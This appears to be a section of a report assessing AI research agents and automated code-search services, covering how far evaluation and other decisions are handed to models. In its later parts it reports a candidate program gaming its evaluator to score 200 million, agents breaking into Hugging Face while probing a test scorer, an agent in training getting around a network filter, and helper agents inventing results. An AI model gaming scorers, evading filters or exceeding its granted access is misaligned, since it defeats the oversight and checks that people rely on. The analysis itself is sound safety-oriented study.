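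It is hard to tell how much Co-Scientist contributed to the other successes. Whether three hits out of five is remarkable depends on how often drugs that oncologists pick unaided pass the same test. One of the three, binimetinib, had already reached a clinical trial in leukaemia patients, where it had limited effect. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* makes the justified but limited claim that, in settings guided by experts, the system generated candidates that cell experiments supported. That is still useful, because an expert spent less than an hour on the prompt for the leukaemia study and about three hours on the final selection.

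In another application, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in unpublished work. After two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer that these pieces of DNA interact with the tails of various viruses that infect bacteria, which lets the DNA enter more species. This is good evidence that the system can answer a well-chosen question, but the microbiologists had chosen the question and knew that it could be answered.

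### Robin and Kosmos

Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, feeds laboratory results back into the search. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), its agents Crow and Falcon search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses data. In the main demonstration, people asked Robin for new treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. It proposed helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear away debris, and suggested drugs that block an enzyme called ROCK. After a round of laboratory tests, it analysed the data and proposed the next round.

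Ripasudil was the strongest drug in these tests, and a follow-up experiment on gene activity pointed to the gene ABCA1. *Robin* (2025) claims the system was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease because of this effect, although researchers had already suggested them for the wet form. The evidence comes from experiments on cells, not patients.

Robin also uses a language model as a tournament judge, but only to decide which ideas reach the laboratory. Experiments on cells then test whether those ideas work, and the next round builds on the results. An error by the judge can waste an experiment or exclude a good drug, but it can't make a failed drug count as a success. The experiments partly fill the role of the evaluator in a fixed loop, but they provide very few evaluations.

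Kosmos runs for much longer but has no laboratory. A scientist gives it an objective and a dataset. In each cycle it launches up to ten literature searches and data analyses, writes summaries of the results into a structured "world model", and uses that model to choose the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers in up to 12 hours. The system stops when it judges the objective complete and writes three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

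To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Scientists then tried to confirm each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Type of statement | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
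| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos is least reliable on interpretations, which are where a discovery would appear. Its accuracy on them was estimated from only 19 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. Even at the overall accuracy of 79.4 per cent, a reader has much to check, because if a conclusion depends on five separate statements, all five will be right only about 32 per cent of the time.

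The paper also claims that one run does the equivalent of about six months of a scientist's work, based on the average of seven estimates by collaborating research groups. Mitchener and colleagues separately estimated 4.1 months by assuming 15 minutes per paper and two hours per data analysis. This second estimate measures activity, so a run would look more productive if it read more irrelevant papers.

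Three of the paper's seven discoveries reproduce findings that Kosmos had not accessed during the run. In one, the system received measurements of chemicals from the brains of cooled mice and was asked to find the changes that protect the brain. Like the original researchers, it settled on the recycling of DNA and RNA building blocks, and 9 of its top 15 chemicals were also in their top 15. It then tried to rule out a rival explanation, but the team does not consider that step conclusive because the data were a snapshot and could not show how fast the chemicals were forming.

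### What people still decide

| Decision | The AI Scientist (without a template) | Co-Scientist | Kosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | A person names a field or theme, and the model proposes questions. People chose among them for the workshop | A scientist sets the goal, and the model proposes hypotheses | A scientist sets the objective and supplies the data. The model proposes hypotheses |
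| The evaluator | Models judge experiments and papers by criteria that people wrote | A model judges the tournament. Experts and laboratory tests judge the winners | The model judges its own findings. People check them afterwards |
| Which past attempts to read | A model picks the node to extend, within preset rules | The ranking and the agents' instructions determine it | The model queries its own records |
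| The candidate | The model | The model | The model |
| When to test | The harness runs each program at once | People decide which hypotheses go to the laboratory | The model, by assigning analyses |
| What to remember | The harness stores every node, and the model keeps notes | The harness stores hypotheses and ratings, and the model adds summaries | The model updates its records |
| The search rule itself | Fixed stages and tree search | Fixed roles. A supervising agent shifts effort between them | A fixed cycle |
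| Access to outside tools | People provide code execution, literature search and datasets | People provide web search, databases and some specialised models | People provide literature search and data analysis |
| When to stop | Preset criteria and budgets | The supervising agent | The model, within a time limit |

Kosmos makes five of the nine decisions, no more than CORAL's agents do, but unlike them it also has a share in the first two. A CORAL agent that pursues a bad idea gets a bad score from a program that someone else wrote. When Kosmos misreads its data, however, there may be nothing in the run to contradict it, and the error then reaches a person as a confidently worded claim with a citation.

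Co-Scientist lets scientists intervene during a run as well as at its start and end. They can refine the goal, review hypotheses and enter their own ideas in the tournament. Google's AI co-mathematician, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in May 2026, also keeps a person involved as it works. That person can correct a poor question before the system has done much work on it. But progress then depends on people again, and by Amdahl's law the time they take limits how much the whole process can speed up. Gwern expects developers to remove this bottleneck.

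### When the authors of a question grade the answer

The evidence so far comes mostly from the systems' own developers. The most informative independent assessment is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which uses a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the paper's authors to grade the result as conference reviewers. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

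They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other called for a method of detecting when new data differ from the data a tabular model usually receives. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model calls, GPU credits, its own computer and open web access.

Both authors rejected the results. The paper on personas got 2 out of 6 ("reject"), and the one on tables got 1 ("strong reject"). The graders objected to hand-picked or artificial data, conclusions that didn't follow, and writing that was hard to understand. Viet Nguyen said the second paper made "a huge leap" from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal could work.

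The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed GPU machines, and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the harness, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 surveyed collaborators had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both graders said these resembled their own early approaches. The problems began when those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, after small and weak tests, then spent the remaining 110 hours without changing direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

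The agents could also get automated reviews of their drafts, which identified many of the flaws that human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One outside reviewing tool, more lenient than the rest, recommended accepting early drafts, though the agents' own reviewer never did. Both agents cited the outside tool's recommendation in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a hint that models judge research better than they produce it, but they note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

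They found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time. This is reassuring about the agents' honesty, but there were too few runs to rule out rarer misconduct.

The study has clear limits. It covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some graders are co-authors of the study. Members of its core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result.

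A different model did not clearly do better. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. It found a real dataset, where Claude had mostly used artificial ones, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and like Claude it failed to make a new contribution. The team plans further runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and its findings could soon be out of date.

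In AIDE², by contrast, the harness used a private score to decide which rewrites to keep, and the search beat a strong hand-built agent. The agents in the shadow evaluations had similar skills but no such score, so they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. So far, being able to search well has not made agents able to judge when a result is worth having.

### Should the problem evolve as well?

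Robert Lange, who led the work on ShinkaEvolve and helped build The AI Scientist, argues that discovery needs problems to evolve along with solutions. A search with a fixed problem can only improve its solutions to that problem, even if a slightly different problem would be easier to solve or more revealing.

FunSearch's work on cap sets supports him. The original search improved the capacity bound, but changing the problem to a search for symmetric solutions improved it by more than four times as much. The researchers made that change themselves, after reading a solution that the program had found.

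Current research agents rarely use their results to choose new questions. As Lu and colleagues describe it, The AI Scientist builds its archive of ideas before the experiments start, so a surprising result can alter the rest of that project but doesn't lead to a new question. Kosmos uses earlier results to choose each cycle's tasks, but keeps the objective set by a human scientist throughout.

None of the experiments on these systems tests Lange's claim directly. A test could run the same research agent on the same budget in two ways, once holding it to its first question and once letting it revise the question after each result. Experts would then grade the findings without knowing which setup produced them.

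The shadow evaluations come closest to a search in which problems evolve, but their agents moved to questions they could finish. One was supposed to build a detector, failed, and ended up arguing that no such detector could exist. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, observed that its agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." A person who changes the question usually wants one that will teach them more, and a search in which problems evolve would need some way to prefer that kind of change. That requires a measure of how interesting a problem is, which for now is either a person's judgement or a model's rating from 1 to 10.

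### Choosing a question and setting an aim

A system can choose its own question and still work entirely towards someone else's aim. The AI Scientist chose on its own to study a penalty on abrupt changes in a network, but its developers had given it the workshop's theme, described what a good idea looks like and told it to write a paper. In the template-based version, the prompt even gives the model a motive by describing it as an "ambitious AI PhD student" who wants to publish. Similarly, Kosmos decides which chemicals to look at only because a scientist wants to know what protects a cooled brain.

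A system would be setting its own aims if it pursued an end that no person or prompt had supplied, for example by continuing with a topic after the task was over or acquiring resources for a project of its own. The published accounts of these systems describe no such behaviour. The agents in the shadow evaluations instead left most of their money unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. This is weak evidence about what more persistent models would do.

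The more immediate concern is that an agent may replace its aim with a similar one without anyone deciding to. A fixed loop can't change its stated problem this way, because the evaluator stays the same whatever the model writes. The agent that gave up on building a detector replaced its aim openly, and its graders noticed because they knew the question better than anyone else. A user who hands over a question to avoid months of thinking about it would be less likely to notice.

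## What users and companies have adopted

Most of the systems compared so far come from research papers, and their developers could let a model make as many decisions as they liked. Companies that use search results in production have more reason to be careful, and their choices show how much of the fixed loop is still used in practice.

### AlphaEvolve as a service

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026, seven months after announcing a private preview. According to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), customers supply a starting program with the changeable code marked and an evaluator that returns one or more numbers. This is the same division of work as in the 2025 research system.

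In this service, Google's servers keep the archive, assemble the prompts and call the Gemini models, while the customer's machine fetches each candidate, scores it and sends back the result. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, Google never runs the evaluator, so a company can keep the evaluator and its data private. Splitting the work this way also helps with safety, because the model can reach the evaluator only through the programs it writes.

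Google's advice on scoring has become stricter since the research paper, which allowed the option of having a language model grade candidates. Google Cloud now tells customers to compute the score in code, "never by the LLM, and never by a person", and warns that a model's direct grades are slow, noisy and quickly reward-hacked.

For goals that nobody can put into a formula, it recommends conjoint analysis. An expert looks at pairs of outputs and picks the better one each time, and the customer fits a logistic regression to the choices. In the usual form, each output gets a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the x's are measurable features, and the regression finds the weights w that best fit

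P(expert prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The search then maximises s. A fixed formula gives the same output the same score every time, so no candidate can win because of random variation in grading. But systematic errors remain. For example, if the expert only compared warehouse layouts with 5 to 15 aisles and usually preferred more aisles, the fitted formula would rate a layout with 200 aisles even higher.

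Google is less consistent about how well the loop protects the evaluator. In a tutorial on packing 26 circles, Google tells users that the model "cannot change how a candidate is scored" because the scoring code lies outside the marked block. But in *Reward hacking prevention*, Google Cloud advises customers to confirm that the code outside the block has not changed, reject programs that use functions such as `exec` or `setattr`, and put the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see. These precautions would be unnecessary if the markers were enough. The tutorial's example keeps an evaluation function and the overlap checks in the same file as the evolving code. It also runs candidates with Python's `exec`, which by default runs them inside the calling process. Unless the tutorial's sandbox adds isolation, this is the arrangement that let one candidate in AgentDiscover's audit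 give itself a score of 200 million.

### What customers report

| Customer | What the search changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Klarna | A machine-learning training pipeline | Twice the throughput, after nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks |
| JetBrains | Programming software | Performance up by 15 to 20 per cent |
| FM Logistic | Routes through a warehouse | A 10.4 per cent improvement on an already optimised baseline |
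| Coolblue | A 28-day sales forecast | Error down by over 5 per cent after 200 iterations |
| PacBio | Error correction for DNA sequencing | 30 per cent fewer errors in detecting variants |

These figures come from Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, who collected them from satisfied customers. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) notes that there are no independent benchmarks. A group at Old Dominion University says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a mortality model from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". But Gemini's training data very probably included that literature, so the claim can only mean that nobody put the mortality model into the prompt.

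The testimonials are better evidence about who decides what. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." Coolblue's metric combines accuracy over the first seven days with accuracy over all 28, and strictly penalizes forecasts that are too low because running out of stock loses the shop sales. Choosing such a metric depends on knowing the business. However, every customer on the list had a number to improve, and a company that could not write a test would not have got far enough to appear there.

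Writing the test therefore takes much of the human effort. One practitioner quoted by InfoQ credits the published results mostly to well-designed environments for the model and the search, and thinks the models get too much attention. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenEvolve and similar tools on problems in computer systems, argues that as AI takes over algorithm design, researchers will increasingly focus on formulating problems and giving strategic guidance. This forecast matches what the customers describe and is close to what Drexler predicted.

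### A coding agent in the customer's place

The same service also lets customers have a coding agent build the evaluation harness. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* makes the customer responsible for designing and implementing the evaluator, and its *Use case implementation guidelines* describe two ways to do this. Under Option A, a person writes the starting program, designs the metrics, builds the evaluation harness and chooses the settings. Under Option B, a coding agent helps design the experiment, builds the harness and sets the parameters, using six "skills", or sets of written instructions, that Google supplies.

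According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, AlphaEvolve alone does not accept a plain-language description without working code. With the skills, a user can start from a sentence, such as "Use AlphaEvolve to optimize the code of this model to make it faster," a prompt suggested in Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve*. The prompt doesn't specify how accurate the model must remain, so the agent has to ask or guess. The skills work only for Python and for one stretch of code at a time. Google's announcement mentions the skills but doesn't report how many customers used them to write an evaluator.

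Sakana AI had taken the same step earlier, in February 2026, when ShinkaEvolve gained skills for Claude Code, Codex and other coding agents, according to the company's *Automated Scientific Evolution* (2026). Its *Usage Guide* describes four skills: one sets up a task, another converts an existing project into a task, a third runs the search, and the last collects the best programs for the agent to read.

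With Sakana AI's *Shinka Task Setup Skill*, the agent writes both the starting program and the evaluator, a script called `evaluate.py` that scores candidates. The agent works from a description of the task and asks the user about anything it can't infer. It then does a quick trial run to check that the script runs without errors, returns a numerical score and records whether the candidate was correct.

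An evaluator can pass this test and still be worthless. The faulty evaluator for the signal-processing task ran and returned a number, even though it accepted two samples in place of a whole signal. The skill's Python template includes a validation function that approves every result until someone replaces it, while its template for other languages marks every candidate as incorrect, with a score of zero, until someone fills in the scoring. If an agent forgets to write a correctness check, its search will appear to work with the Python template but fail visibly with the other.

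A person normally stays involved once the search starts. Sakana AI's *Shinka Run CLI Skill* requires the agent to stop after each batch of programs, summarise the results, and ask the user what to try next and which failures to avoid. The agent then turns the answer into new instructions for the model. OpenEvolve's users do the same job by hand. The agent must also confirm settings such as the budget, the number of rounds and the models, but neither skill includes a step in which the user reads and approves the evaluator. If the user asks for fully autonomous execution, the agent may run batch after batch without asking.

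The loop inside ShinkaEvolve stays fixed, but a coding agent may have written the test, chosen the settings and decided to continue. Inspecting the loop alone would not reveal this. The agent takes over these decisions from a person, not from the harness. The proposing model still can't change the test, so the fourth premise of the safety argument holds for that model, but not for an agent that wrote the test and sees the results after each batch. Sakana AI instructs the agent not to overwrite an existing evaluator without consent, but that instruction does not technically prevent the agent from doing so.

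Few people seem to use the set-up skill so far. One public directory, which first listed Sakana AI's *Shinka Task Setup Skill* (2026) in March, counted 218 installs, while about 1,400 GitHub users had starred the project. Neither number measures use very well, since people can install skills without using that directory and can star a project they never run. ShinkaEvolve's best-known use came before the skills existed, when it supported Team Unagi, the winners of the 2025 ICFP programming contest, according to Sakana AI's *shinka-run* (2026).

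### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a system called autoresearch that has no islands, grid or sampling rule. A coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model, and the whole project consists of three files. One prepares the data, another (`train.py`) trains the model, and the third holds the agent's instructions in ordinary language. The agent repeats a short cycle:

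1. Read the code and the results so far, and choose a change.
2. Edit `train.py`.
3. Train the model for about five minutes.
4. Measure how well it predicts text it has not seen.
5. Keep the edit if the measure has improved, and otherwise restore the previous version.

The blog techntrek (2026) puts the pace at about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The agent may not install new packages or alter the data preparation or the evaluation. The measure is bits per byte:

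bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p_i

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and B is the length of the test text in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens prevents an agent from improving its score just by cutting the text into smaller, easier pieces. For example, a model that needs 4 bits to predict each four-byte piece and a model that needs 5 bits to predict each five-byte piece both score 1.0, although the second has a higher error per piece.

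Karpathy left the agent running for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3 per cent. When so many edits are tested against the same measure, some will look helpful by luck. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model twice as deep, where edits that had only been lucky on the small model should not have helped. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11 per cent. The changes clearly helped as a group, but this does not show that each one did.

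Other people soon applied the method to other tasks. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on a model trained on company data, according to Fortune. He then applied a variant to Liquid, Shopify's software for turning templates into web pages, which dates from 2005. Willison (2026) recorded that Lütke's proposed changes made Liquid 53 per cent faster and cut its memory allocations by 61 per cent. This use requires tests that the pages are still correct, as well as measurements of speed.

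Autoresearch drops the population framework but keeps a human-written evaluator, much as AgentDiscover does. Its protection is simpler than AgentDiscover's separate containers. In techntrek's listing of the files, the data-preparation file is labeled "DO NOT TOUCH". The user's file permissions determine whether an agent could ignore that label.

### Cognizant's circle-packing record

Cognizant, an IT services company, used a similar loop on the circle-packing problem with 27 circles instead of 26. According to Cognizant's *A Self-Improving AI Agent Just Broke a Math Record* (2026), a coding agent built on Claude found an arrangement whose radii add up to 2.685979, which is 0.023 per cent more than the 2.685350 record D. W. Cantrell set in 2011. Packomania, a reference site for packing records, has accepted the arrangement. The agent only matched the best known value for 26 circles, on which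 AI developers have spent far more effort, and it fell short of the records for larger numbers of circles.

People chose the problem and supplied a fixed benchmark, and the agent wrote the solver. It noticed that the radii are easy to find once the centres are in place. If d_ij is the distance between the centres of circles i and j, and b_i the distance from centre i to the nearest side, the task is to maximise r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₇ subject to

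r_i + r_j ≤ d_ij and 0 ≤ r_i ≤ b_i

With the centres fixed, every d_ij and b_i is a constant, so finding the best radii is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The solver therefore only searches over the 54 coordinates of the centres, instead of all 81 numbers, including the radii. It tries many random starting layouts, then slightly shrinks the circles in the best result so that none overlap.

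Anyone can verify the record by checking the arrangement, but the account of how the agent found it depends on trusting Cognizant. The team ran six improvement loops, and the record came from the one that could rewrite its own improvement process. The team then tested every version of the solver 50 times. The first version, which cost $2.48 to produce, already reached the record in 10 per cent of its runs. About $12 of further self-improvement raised this to 14 per cent, and Cognizant concludes that self-improvement made the solver more reliable.

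The data don't support that conclusion, because success rates of 10 and 14 per cent amount to only five and seven successes in 50 runs. If both versions succeeded 12 per cent of the time, the gap between two sets of 50 runs would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points, more than the observed gap of four. Rerunning the first solver is also an easy way to make it reliable, since 22 runs at 10 per cent give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Most of the result seems to come from one good program by a strong model and from repeated restarts. Cognizant reports no result for a fixed loop with the same model and budget on 27 circles, so the record shows that an agent now costs little to try, but not that the search needs one.

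### Inside the AI companies

The companies that build the models also measure how much of their own research they delegate to them. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads", which Anthropic labels AL4, means that Claude does the work under human supervision. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. These ratings could be wrong in the same way as a model's grades for its own papers, although a consistent bias would distort the share in each month more than the increase from February to August.

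OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people still setting the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agent completed successfully. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, which used open questions instead of well-defined tasks, agents managed the engineering but failed on the research judgment.

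Neither company's measure records who wrote the tests. If Claude tunes a model against a benchmark, the project could count as work that Claude led whether a human or Claude wrote the benchmark.

The same companies have also paused parts of this work. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. In August OpenAI announced that it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

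OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in training got around a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The pause covered all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had further safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Both accounts involve agents with tools and network access. A fixed loop needs only replies from a model without tools, so the pause on "tool-using inference" would not cover it.

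The pauses show that a company can slow down while competing with rivals, at least for weeks and after something has gone wrong. People did not take back decisions permanently, because the agents were to resume work once containment had been improved.

### Convenience, performance and rivalry

People may hand decisions to a model because it saves them work, because it gives better results, or because competitors are doing it. These motives often lead to the same choice, but not always.

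Convenience best explains why users let an agent draft the evaluator. None of the experiments discussed so far shows that a search does better when an agent writes its evaluator, and Google and Sakana AI don't claim that it does. They offer the skills as an easier way to get started.

Convenience and performance are harder to separate as reasons for handing the search itself to an agent. Sakana AI's skills and autoresearch appeared before the CORAL paper in April 2026, so their first users could not have relied on its comparison with fixed loops. They may have judged from their own results. But Karpathy's and Lütke's reported figures compare the code before and after the search, and an established fixed loop might have found the same improvements. Autoresearch is also far simpler to set up than an archive with islands and a dozen settings, which would attract users even if it searched no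 better.

Of the possible reasons for adoption, competition between companies has the weakest evidence. Google's skills were available five months after Sakana AI's, which may mean that Google was keeping up with a competitor, or equally that both companies noticed their users had started working through coding agents. The economic argument for agents implies strong competitive pressure on AI companies, and such pressure might explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months. Better models would also produce that rise, even without competition.

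Google is well placed to test whether the convenience of its skills makes evaluators easier to exploit. The skills work only for Python, so customers who use other languages must still set up their experiments without them. Google could invite both groups to submit their evaluators, try the same known exploits on each, and compare how many succeed. Because the groups may differ in expertise and in the problems they bring, a better-controlled comparison would have a person and an agent each write an evaluator for the same Python task, then try the exploits on both.
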